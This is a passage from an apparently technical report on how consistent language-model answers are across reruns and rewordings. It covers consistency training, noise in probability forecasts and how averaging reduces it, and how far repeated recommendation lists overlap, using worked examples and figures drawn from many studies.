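Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes consistency training as rewarding stability between a clean prompt and an altered one, without directly teaching a new answer. The training can act on the probabilities of output tokens or on the model's internal states. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a related method, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), which trains the model on the correct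 output for both versions and penalizes differences between the two sets of output probabilities.

Such training can work well on questions with known answers. *RoParQ* reports that fine-tuning on paraphrases made small models as consistent as much larger ones. Sadrieh ran a harder test. He trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets covering new tasks. Each dataset had 4 to 15 human-written templates.

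Sadrieh's own method addresses a conflict that arises when a model learns from several wordings at once. Each wording produces a gradient, which specifies how much to change each of the model's weights and in which direction. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions for 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their size.

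The method, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of values in each gradient to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients in that direction. Suppose three wordings give a weight gradients of +4, +3 and −2. The ordinary average is 1.67, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −2 and uses 3.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, sets random values to zero instead of the smallest ones.

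Sadrieh calculated how much the score on each question varied across templates. He left out questions that a model failed under every template, because consistent failure would look like stability. Both methods roughly halved this variance in the two smallest models, compared with the other kinds of training. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh had trained only a small set of added weights. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but it didn't reduce the variance.

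PPCL did best on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. On the Llama models, it made the output probabilities more alike for the tasks and wordings used in training, but this gain did not carry over to new tasks. That is a serious limit for open-ended use, where people bring questions and phrasings that developers have not prepared for.

Sadrieh trained the two small models to give equivalent prompts more similar hidden states than unrelated prompts. The measure of this separation rose from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both, but the variance of their answers across templates stayed the same or got slightly worse. This doesn't refute Liu and Chu's account, because the experiment compared only the directions of the hidden states, not the full distance between them.

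Sadrieh also examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially unstable. The Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, including one it got wrong every time.

### From answer keys to open-ended judgments

A benchmark with an answer key can miss changes that would matter in an open-ended judgment. If the correct answer is Paris and a model answers Lyon under one wording and Marseille under another, the benchmark records two wrong answers and no instability. Scoring answers as right or wrong would also miss most changes in a recommendation. Supplier A and supplier B may both be reasonable choices, but a company that follows the recommendation would end up with a different supplier depending on the wording.

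Some evidence does come from open-ended tasks. Qin and colleagues repeated their analysis on varied instructions, with paraphrased and reordered prompts, and again found that fine-tuned and larger models were less sensitive. They still measured the model's score for a reference answer, which doesn't show whether a written recommendation would change. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) contrasts steady decisions under explicit rules with greater susceptibility in open-ended evaluation. If this contrast holds generally, structured tests would make models look steadier than they are when giving advice.

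Xie and colleagues took 12,000 complex instructions, including creative writing and programming tasks, and produced ten rewrites of each. One model answered all 132,000 prompts and another scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score between versions, and this variation accounted for 70% of the differences in average score. Part of this link may be mechanical, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Some of the rewrites also changed the task, as the hedges did, so lower scores on them don't necessarily indicate a fault in the model.

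Xie and colleagues also built a program that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions, for example turning "Check the inputs" into "Validate function parameters". It reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%, partly because the rewritten questions are narrower. A person who wants advice can also narrow a question by naming the criteria that matter, but only after deciding what they are. The study's scores measure quality, not content, so two opposite recommendations could both get 90 and count as no variation.

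Other researchers have paraphrased shopping queries and medical prompts, which are closer to what people ask in practice. Any such test needs several runs of each wording, because otherwise a tester could mistake run-to-run variance, which was large in the customer-feedback experiment, for an effect of the wording.

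## Probability forecasts

Once the outcome of an event is known, the Brier score can measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses because its answers vary from run to run.

### What noise costs

Suppose a model forecasts whether a merger will close. Four runs of the same prompt give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the merger closes. The runs' Brier scores are 0.01, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.21. The mean forecast, 0.6, would have scored 0.16. The difference of 0.05 is the variance of the four forecasts.

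The six forecasts in the earlier example with two wordings followed the same rule, which holds for any set of forecasts. Let $p$ be the forecast from one run, $m$ the mean over all runs, and $y$ the outcome. Each run's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

$$p - y = (p - m) + (m - y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives $(p-m)^2 + 2(p-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2$. The middle term averages to zero over the runs, because forecasts above the mean balance those below it. This leaves

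$$E[(p-y)^2] = (m-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first term on the right is the score of the mean forecast, and the second is the amount that noise adds to the average score. The second term does not depend on the outcome. If the merger had failed, the four runs' scores would have averaged 0.41, which is 0.36 + 0.05.

Averaging $n$ independent runs reduces the variance to $\mathrm{Var}(p)/n$, so two runs remove half of the expected penalty from noise, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. The first term remains because every run shares that error, although averaging different models may cancel some of it. A single run can still score far better than the mean, as the run that gave 0.9 did, but nobody could have known in advance which run to pick.

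### How large the scatter is

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting system called AuditForecast five times on each of 50 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The standard deviation of a question's five forecasts averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It was below 0.10 for at least 94% of the questions. For a typical question with a mean forecast of 0.60, most runs would fall between about 0.56 and 0.64.

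AuditForecast makes the model build its forecast in steps. The model first estimates a base probability, using a quantitative method where one fits. It then looks for developments that the estimate leaves out and assigns each a number to multiply the odds by (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The model started from a price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, which gave a base probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, by 0.78 for the shares' recent failures to hold above $300, and by 1.12 for good company results. The final odds of 0.229 correspond to a probability of 0.19. The shares closed below $300.

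Runs can diverge at several points in such a calculation, some more important than others. The 1.53% figure blended two estimates, and using only one of them would have barely changed the base probability, to 0.23 or 0.24. Leaving out the failures to hold above $300 would have raised the final forecast from 0.19 to 0.23. Cao and colleagues found such omissions. Among forecasts for different stocks on the same day, only about half counted news about a ceasefire with Iran as a factor, although it was driving the market and often appeared in the model's own search summaries.

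An agent that weighs its evidence in prose has more freedom, so its forecasts may vary more from run to run, but the stability test covered only AuditForecast. Three other research agents gave probabilities of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.75 for the Apple question, but these differences are between systems and don't measure run-to-run variance.

In a second study, *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They made three calls for each of 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025. The standard deviation across the three calls averaged 2.2 points, and differences between survey responses, rather than between repeated calls, accounted for about 96% of the total variance.

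Such a share depends on how much the questions differ as well as on how steady the model is. Suppose a model's runs on any question have a standard deviation of 3 points, so their variance is 9. If the average answers to different questions have a standard deviation of 15, their variance is 225, and the share is 225/234, or 96%. If the average answers have a standard deviation of only 4, the share falls to 16/25, or 64%, even though the model is just as steady.

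The CFO prompts varied greatly because they covered 24 years of booms and crises, and many included up to 12 of the executive's earlier ratings, which the model had to treat as a strong guide. These earlier ratings made the answers differ more between executives, and probably also kept repeated answers for the same executive close together. Within a given quarter, the model's ratings for executives without earlier ratings were only about 25% as spread out as the real ones, compared with 90% for executives with them. The share for first-time respondents alone would probably be below 96%. The ratings are predictions of what a person would say, so they have no Brier score.

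Researchers can also estimate scatter from the accuracy gained by averaging. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several agents search the news and forecast the same event independently. The 498 test questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data. Single forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and taking the mean of ten forecasts per question improved this to 0.1140.

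If averaging ten runs removes 90% of the variance, a single run has a variance of 0.0042/0.9, or about 0.0047, and a standard deviation of roughly 0.07. This estimate, inferred from the two scores, is imprecise because the single score comes from one randomly chosen forecast per question. Another comparison in the same paper gives a single score of 0.1199, which would imply a standard deviation of about 0.08.

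The same calculation works for two newer studies. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and 1,587 ForecastBench questions. One run scored 0.1517 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took five forecasts from the open model GPT-OSS-120b on each of 965 questions. The single forecasts averaged 0.1861 and the median of five scored 0.1788. The estimate for GPT-OSS-120b is rougher because the identity is exact for means but only approximate for medians.

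| Study | Forecaster | Standard deviation across runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | Measured |
| Alur and colleagues | Agents with news search | 0.07 to 0.08 | Inferred |
| Turtel and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120b, fixed news summaries | about 0.10 | Inferred |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with web search | about 0.11 | Inferred |

AuditForecast's measured figure is an average of standard deviations. The inferred figures come from average variances, which give more weight to questions with wide scatter, so AuditForecast looks somewhat steadier by comparison. The questions also differed, and AuditForecast's main test set contained only events due within a week. GPT-OSS-120b read the same news summaries in every run, so its scatter cannot come from different searches.

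By these estimates, noise made up about 4% of the single-run Brier score for the AIA agents and 7% for GPT-5.1, so most of the score would remain however many runs were averaged. But noise still matters to someone who acts on one forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.11, a question with a mean forecast of 0.50 will often get 0.40 or 0.60 in a single run.

### Averaging and the alternatives

Alur and colleagues call individual runs unstable because a run may miss a key piece of information, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate (how often similar events happen), or reach an unusual opinion by chance. To see how many runs were needed, they drew samples from 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions. The Brier score fell sharply between one and five forecasts and only modestly between five and 15, as the identity predicts.

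They also tried having another model combine ten forecasts on the ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model investigates disagreements with new searches | 0.1125 |

Picking one forecast loses the benefit of averaging unless the model can tell which runs are better, and here its choices were little better than random. A model that wrote its own forecast tended to put too much weight on outliers. In the most successful method, the model found points on which the runs disagreed, such as the correct base rate, and searched for evidence to settle them. The system replaced the mean only if the model had high confidence in its correction.

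Averaging does not remove errors that the runs share. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 0.5, for example by answering 0.60 when 0.85 would be justified. They corrected this with Platt scaling. Their version multiplies the log odds by about 1.73, which turns 0.70 into 0.81 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. Applying it to the mean of ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The complete system also scored 0.1076, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1110 scored by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

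When Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to single GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. One likely reason is that the correction also magnifies noise. It would widen the gap between two runs that gave 0.50 and 0.70 from 20 points to 31, so a run that was too high by chance would also look overconfident. The two studies used different forecasters and questions, so noise may explain only part of the difference.

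### Forecasts that contradict each other

When a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation don't sum to 100%, anyone can spot the error before the outcome is known. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models this way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) developed the idea into ten checks for probability forecasts. One compares the forecasts for an event and its negation, another compares the forecasts for two paraphrases, and others cover combinations such as "A and B" or "B if A happens".

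Their main measure treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a forecast $p$ of an event and a forecast $q$ of its negation, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of about 0.06, even though their sum is also 0.10 away from 1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a change of a few percentage points makes a large difference to the odds.

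OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52% on questions based on news articles. It failed the paraphrase checks about as often, at 56% and 53%. Passing a paraphrase check only requires recognizing that two questions are the same, so these failures must come from prompt sensitivity, run-to-run variance or both.

Noise alone can cause many consistency failures. Suppose a forecaster's average answers are perfectly coherent and close to 0.5, with individual answers normally distributed around them. If the standard deviation is 0.07, two forecasts that should sum to 1 will miss by more than 0.10 about 31% of the time. At 0.11, this happens about half the time. Paleka and colleagues expected some variation between runs, so their measure rises smoothly with the size of the discrepancy instead of treating every discrepancy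 as a serious fault.

The negation error splits in the same way as the Brier score. With $m_p$ and $m_q$ for the mean forecasts of an event and its negation, and independent runs,

$$E[(p+q-1)^2] = (m_p+m_q-1)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term is a contradiction that averaging cannot remove. The other two are noise, which averaging ten runs of each question would reduce by 90%.

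Yuan and colleagues report that averaging ten runs reduced the squared negation error by 76%, from 0.0468 to 0.0112, and improved the Brier score by 6.6%. If each question got ten runs, we can infer from the two error values that noise made up about 85% of the original negation error and lasting contradiction about 15%.

It also depends on which forecasts the researchers averaged. In one part of the appendix, they describe running the forecaster ten times for each original question, which could mean that they ran the negated versions only once. Elsewhere they describe ten runs of every question, including the related ones. The second reading fits the result better, because averaging only the original questions could have reduced the error by at most 45% if the negated ones were equally noisy.

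Forecasts were probably noisier on the negated questions. The Brier scores imply a variance of about 0.011 for the original questions, but the total noise in the negation error was about 0.040, which leaves 0.029 for the negated versions. GPT-5.1's lower accuracy on the negated questions also suggests this. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the originals and 0.176 on the negations, whereas a coherent forecaster would have the same score on both.

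Noise explains much less of the error when a question has several possible outcomes. Suppose a central bank must raise, hold or cut its interest rate. The three probabilities should sum to 1, but a model asked about each outcome separately may give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. For sets of questions like this, averaging ten runs reduced the squared error of the sum by only 21%, from 0.2237 to 0.1763. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the single-run error would remain however many runs were averaged. The sum typically differed from 1 by about 0.47 in single runs and 0.42 after averaging. Averaging more runs would therefore fix most contradictions between an event and its negation, but few of those among several alternatives.

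### Making related forecasts agree

Making forecasts consistent is easy, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction with the smallest total change, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast less accurate.

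Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

Consistency still somewhat predicted accuracy across the 2024 models tested. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so that check is a poor guide to which forecaster is more accurate.

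Yuan and colleagues used the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which numbers to change. For every original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the negation, alternative outcomes, and easier or harder versions of the same event. Each group averaged about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 then researched and forecast each question separately.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in a group and revised the forecasts. The researchers trained it to reduce the Brier score, the contradictions and the distance from GPT-5.1's original numbers, with roughly equal weight on each. The model answered "yes" or "no" instead of writing a probability, and the researchers calculated the forecast from the probabilities it assigned to the two words, so the final step added no random draw.

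The test questions came out between May and July 2026, after the smaller model's release. The table shows changes from single GPT-5.1 forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The contradiction column combines the errors for negations and for sets of alternatives.

| Method | Brier score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
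| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts agree | +4.0% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

The full method was clearly more consistent than the mean of ten runs, but its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The last two rows suggest that most of the gain in accuracy came from reading the reasoning. Without it, the model could still make the numbers agree but improved their accuracy much less. When the model read ten runs of the same question, its Brier score was almost as good as with related questions, but contradictions were more common, so the related questions helped mainly with consistency.

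### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues add a third part, information, to the split between noise and bias. They use a statistical model that Ville Satopää and others published in 2021, which defines the parts as follows:

- Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that goes with what actually happens.
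- Noise is the part of the variation that has nothing to do with what happens.

Noise in this sense includes variation between questions that is unrelated to the outcomes, as well as run-to-run variance. If a language model always added ten points to its forecast when a question mentioned a celebrity, and such mentions had no link to the outcomes, the statistical model would count the added points as noise even if the answers were identical in every run.

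Information needs its own category because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without being useful. In the study's test set, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecaster that always answered 28.5% would have no run-to-run variance and no overall bias, but its Brier score would be 0.204. GPT-OSS-120b did better, at 0.186, even though its forecasts varied from run to run.

The researchers trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120b on past events, changing only the rule used to score the forecasts. All five rules were proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The table compares three of the versions. The last three columns estimate how much each part improved on the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. A negative number means that the part got worse.

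| Scoring rule in training | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasizes forecasts near 0.5 | 0.1731 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but the logarithmic rule produced less noise and the Brier rule produced more information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisier forecaster with little bias may be better when users can average repeated forecasts, while a steadier one suits users who act on a single forecast.

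The scores from repeated runs fit this suggestion. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the version trained with the Brier rule by 0.0038 and the one trained with the logarithmic rule by 0.0026, which widened the Brier version's lead from 0.0005 to 0.0017. That lead is small, and the ranking is uncertain. When the researchers repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds each, the logarithmic versions had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. They again had less noise and less information than the versions trained with the Brier rule.

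## Recommendation lists and priorities

Averaging reduces the noise in forecasts because each run gives a single number. Lists of recommended products or ranked priorities are harder to combine and can differ in several ways at once. A second run may name different items, put the same items in a different order, list fewer items, or put a different item first.

### Measuring the difference between two lists

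The strictest test is whether two runs gave exactly the same list. The Jaccard index gives partial credit for shared items but ignores their order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. It compares the top item of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and records the fraction that the lists share at each depth. With $A_d$ for the fraction shared at depth $d$,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

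The constant $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink further down the list. At $p = 0.7$, agreement on the top item has a weight of 30%, on the top two 21%, and on the top three 15%. Real lists are finite, so one common version assumes that agreement continues at the same level past the end of the list.

Suppose one run recommends headphones from Sony, Bose, Apple and Sennheiser, in that order. The table compares this list with three hypothetical lists from a second run.

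| Second run | Jaccard index | RBO ($p = 0.7$) | Same first item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, Sony, Apple, Sennheiser | 1.00 | 0.70 | No |
| Sony, Bose, Apple, JBL | 0.60 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Sony, Bose | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |

The Jaccard index does not reflect that the first item changed in the top row. RBO gives the shortened list in the bottom row a perfect score, even though the list has only half as many options.

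### Why exact repeats are rare

In the best-known audit, conducted in late 2025, the market-research company SparkToro and Gumshoe, which sells tracking of brands in AI answers, had 600 volunteers ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 questions on subjects ranging from chef's knives to cancer hospitals. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in total. The same recommendation list came back less than once in 100 times, and the same list in the same order about once in 1,000, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*.

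In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), co-founder Rand Fishkin estimates that someone would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it in the same order. His team counted different products from one manufacturer as a single brand, so differences in product names can't explain the result. But volunteers ran the questions, so differences between their accounts or locations may have added to the run-to-run variance.

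Exact repeats can be rare even when a model is fairly consistent. Suppose there are ten good brands, and each appears in 80% of answers independently of the others. Two runs both include a given brand 64% of the time and both omit it 4% of the time, so they agree about it 68% of the time. They agree about all ten only 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰), although their average Jaccard index is about 0.67. Graphite, a marketing firm, makes the same argument with weighted coins. The exact combination of heads and tails seldom repeats, but anyone who flips the coins often enough can measure each coin's bias.

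The number of possible answers also affects how often lists repeat. Fishkin's team asked about Volvo dealerships in greater Los Angeles, which has 11, and the models never named more than nine different ones. When asked about science fiction novels, they named more than 200. The dealership lists repeated more often than the novel lists, though still not often.

### How much repeated lists overlap

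The largest audit of overlap, *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), found much more agreement. In July 2026, the researchers put 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran each question on each site 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. The mean Jaccard index between two runs was 0.60. At that level of overlap, two ten-item lists share seven or eight items.

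In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, about one in five pairs of lists contained exactly the same items, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the SparkToro study. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this gap. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues included factual questions and requests for a set number of items, such as three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. The SparkToro volunteers asked for open-ended recommendations without giving a number.

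An audit of shopping advice found far less overlap. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 questions about physical products from real chatbot conversations and asked each one three times in September 2026. The mean Jaccard index was 0.42 for AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows with some search results), 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. Two ten-item lists that share three items have an index of 0.18.

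ChatGPT gave the least stable recommendations of the services compared. Its repeated answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. ChatGPT also stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

The 0.18 is a lower limit, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. For example, two lists of five products that share four have a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67, but if two of the shared products are named slightly differently in the two lists, the measured index falls to 2/8, or 0.25. The AI Overviews figure is less certain than the others, because the researchers recovered an overview from only 134 of 351 searches.

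At the other extreme, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.79 to 0.84. Żatuchin asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity 250 questions, five times each, but counted only ten brands per industry, chosen in advance. Suppose two answers name the same three of these brands, and each adds three brands from outside the ten that the other doesn't mention. Żatuchin's method gives an index of 1, while counting every brand gives 3/9, or 0.33.

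The ten chosen brands missed some important ones. On 19 of the 250 questions, none of the ten appeared in even half of the answers, and on 18 of those the most frequently named brand was not among the ten. Some brands outside the list were named consistently. For example, every answer to a question about delivery apps named Instacart.

Two more studies fall between these extremes. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) repeated Swiss-German questions up to ten times on four AI search services. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for business and consumer recommendations, running each question 30 times.

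| Study | What counts as an item | Matching of names | Web search | Jaccard index between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Any product or brand | No merging of variants | Available | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| Schulte and colleagues | 32 to 51 listed brands per industry | Fixed list | Available | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| Jack and colleagues | Brands that two judge models both marked as recommended | Standardized names | Available | 0.50 to 0.61 |
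| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Any item in the answer | A model merged synonyms | Available | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Żatuchin | Ten chosen brands per industry | Dictionary of aliases | Off for two of three models | 0.79 to 0.84 |

Schulte and colleagues also used a fixed list of brands but found low overlap, so a fixed list does not guarantee a high figure. Their lists were longer than Żatuchin's, and running shoes, the category with the lowest overlap, have many interchangeable brands. Żatuchin also set the temperature to 0.3, which makes the draws less varied, and 55 of his questions named at least one of the brands he was counting. A model asked to compare two companies will usually name both.

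Web search probably lowers the overlap too. When Żatuchin repeated his study seven months later, the sets of brands named by GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which had no search, had a Jaccard index of about 0.88 with their earlier sets. The index was 0.67 for Perplexity, which searches the web for every answer. Perplexity's answers had also become about a third shorter, so search may not be the only reason for its lower overlap.

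Different searches don't explain all the variation, however. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared ChatGPT answers that came from the same search query and cited the same websites. Pairs of these answers had a mean RBO of 0.82, only somewhat higher than the 0.73 for all pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question.

For an ordinary shopping question on a consumer service, the evidence suggests a Jaccard index of about 0.3 to 0.6. Żatuchin's higher figures apply to well-known brands he chose beforehand. Within a single study, Schulte and colleagues found an index below 0.2 for some questions and above 0.8 for others. In *Ask Again*, differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variance in RBO, while topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5%. Answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones, by about 0.2 in RBO. Answers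 were also more stable for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from real users, so tests with invented questions may overstate how consistent models are.

### Which item comes first

In *Ask Again*, two runs named different first items 32% of the time. In 41% of these cases, both lists contained both of those items, in a different order. All 50 runs began with the same item in 315 of the 1,200 combinations of question, service and country, but all 50 gave the same list in only 65.

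Fishkin's argument that the order of recommendations is random and that people should ignore it is too strong for most of the questions in *Ask Again*. One of his examples is City of Hope, a cancer hospital that ChatGPT named in 69 of 71 answers but put first in only a third of them. But in about seven in ten combinations in *Ask Again*, the most common first item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points (for example, 65% of runs against 20%), which would be very unlikely if the order were random.

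A user who sees one answer can't tell whether its first item has a clear lead. Eight runs almost always identified the leader when its lead was at least 40 points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%. In these close cases, reporting how often each item came first, such as "A in 13 of 25 runs and B in 11", is more informative than naming a winner.

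Switching to another service usually changes a list more than asking the same service again. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a mean RBO of 0.69 between runs on the same service and 0.51 between services. On the question about folk sports, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every run, while Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. Repeating the question on any one of these services would not have revealed the disagreement.

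This makes ChatGPT's result in the shopping audit unusual, since its reruns differed from each other about as much as answers from different services did. Part of the reason may be that different spellings of the same product name were not merged. When spelling differences alone keep most items from matching, all the overlaps are low and a real gap between them is harder to detect.

### What stays steady over many runs

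A brand can appear at a stable rate even when individual lists vary. In the SparkToro study, one marketing agency appeared in 85 of 95 answers from Google's AI to a question about e-commerce consultants. Żatuchin calculated the rate at which each of his 50 brands appeared, averaged over all the questions for its industry. The rates from three of the runs had a correlation of 0.998 with those from the other two, and the February rates had a correlation of 0.994 with the September rates.

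These correlations partly reflect large differences in how often brands appear. Deloitte, for example, appeared in 75% of the answers about consulting, while many brands in other industries rarely appeared. Each share also combines hundreds of answers, so a company that asks a single question ten times gets a much rougher estimate. If a brand's true frequency is 70%, the standard error after ten independent runs is about 14 percentage points, so a result of 50% or 90% would not be surprising. After 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 points.

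A steady frequency doesn't help someone who reads only one answer. If a hospital appears in 70% of answers, three in ten patients won't see it, and their lists will still look complete.

A day's gap between runs seems to add little variation. Schulte and colleagues compared the brands in answers from consecutive days over about two months and found an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.45 to 0.59, depending on the industry, which was higher than the 0.33 to 0.48 they found between runs within 24 hours. The two sets of data came from different weeks, so the difference may not mean much, but there is no sign that the answers drift quickly. A brand manager who sees a company disappear from ChatGPT's answer overnight should therefore ask again before looking for a cause.

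### Rewording compared with asking again

Jack and colleagues compared the effect of rerunning a prompt with the effect of rewording it. They separated cosmetic changes, such as replacing "best CRM" with "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), from changes that added a condition, such as "CRM for a SaaS startup under 50 people".

| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 |
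| Same question, models from different companies | 0.33 |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.29 |
| Added region, language or detail | 0.14 |

A good adviser would also change the list when the buyer adds a condition, so the 0.14 is not evidence of a fault. Only the cosmetic changes measure prompt sensitivity. The drop from at least 0.50 to 0.29 suggests that changing "best" to "top" can alter the recommendations more than rerunning the same question does.

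The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the reruns used 50 questions, while the rewordings came from a separate set of about 20, and *Ask Again* shows how much stability depends on the question. If the second set was less stable to begin with, some of the drop was not caused by the rewording. Second, some of the cosmetic changes may have altered the request. "Recommend a CRM" asks for one product, while "What are the best CRMs?" asks for several. If one answer endorses a single product and the other endorses that product and four more, the Jaccard index is only 0.2 even though the answers agree.

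More reasoning made little difference to consistency. When Jack and colleagues raised the effort setting from low to high, the overlap between reruns went from 0.50 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect of rewording changed by at most 0.05. The researchers suggest that reasoning can make runs agree more when a problem has one correct answer, but that runs have no single answer to converge on when many products are suitable.

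SparkToro's results, by contrast, seem to show that wording has little effect on how often each brand is recommended. Fishkin asked volunteers how they would ask for headphone recommendations for a family member who travels, and almost no two wrote similar questions. Gumshoe then ran 142 of these questions 994 times in total across several models. Brand frequencies looked almost the same as when one question was repeated many times, and Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser appeared in most answers.

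Both findings can be true because Jack and colleagues compared pairs of individual answers, while Gumshoe pooled hundreds of answers, which lets the effects of particular wordings cancel out. Headphones also have relatively few well-known brands. When Fishkin's team tried the same test with design agencies for a coffee shop, where thousands of firms could qualify, each firm appeared much less often. Running each wording many times and comparing brand frequencies between wordings would show how much of the difference between the findings comes from pooling.

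### Customer feedback with and without fixed categories

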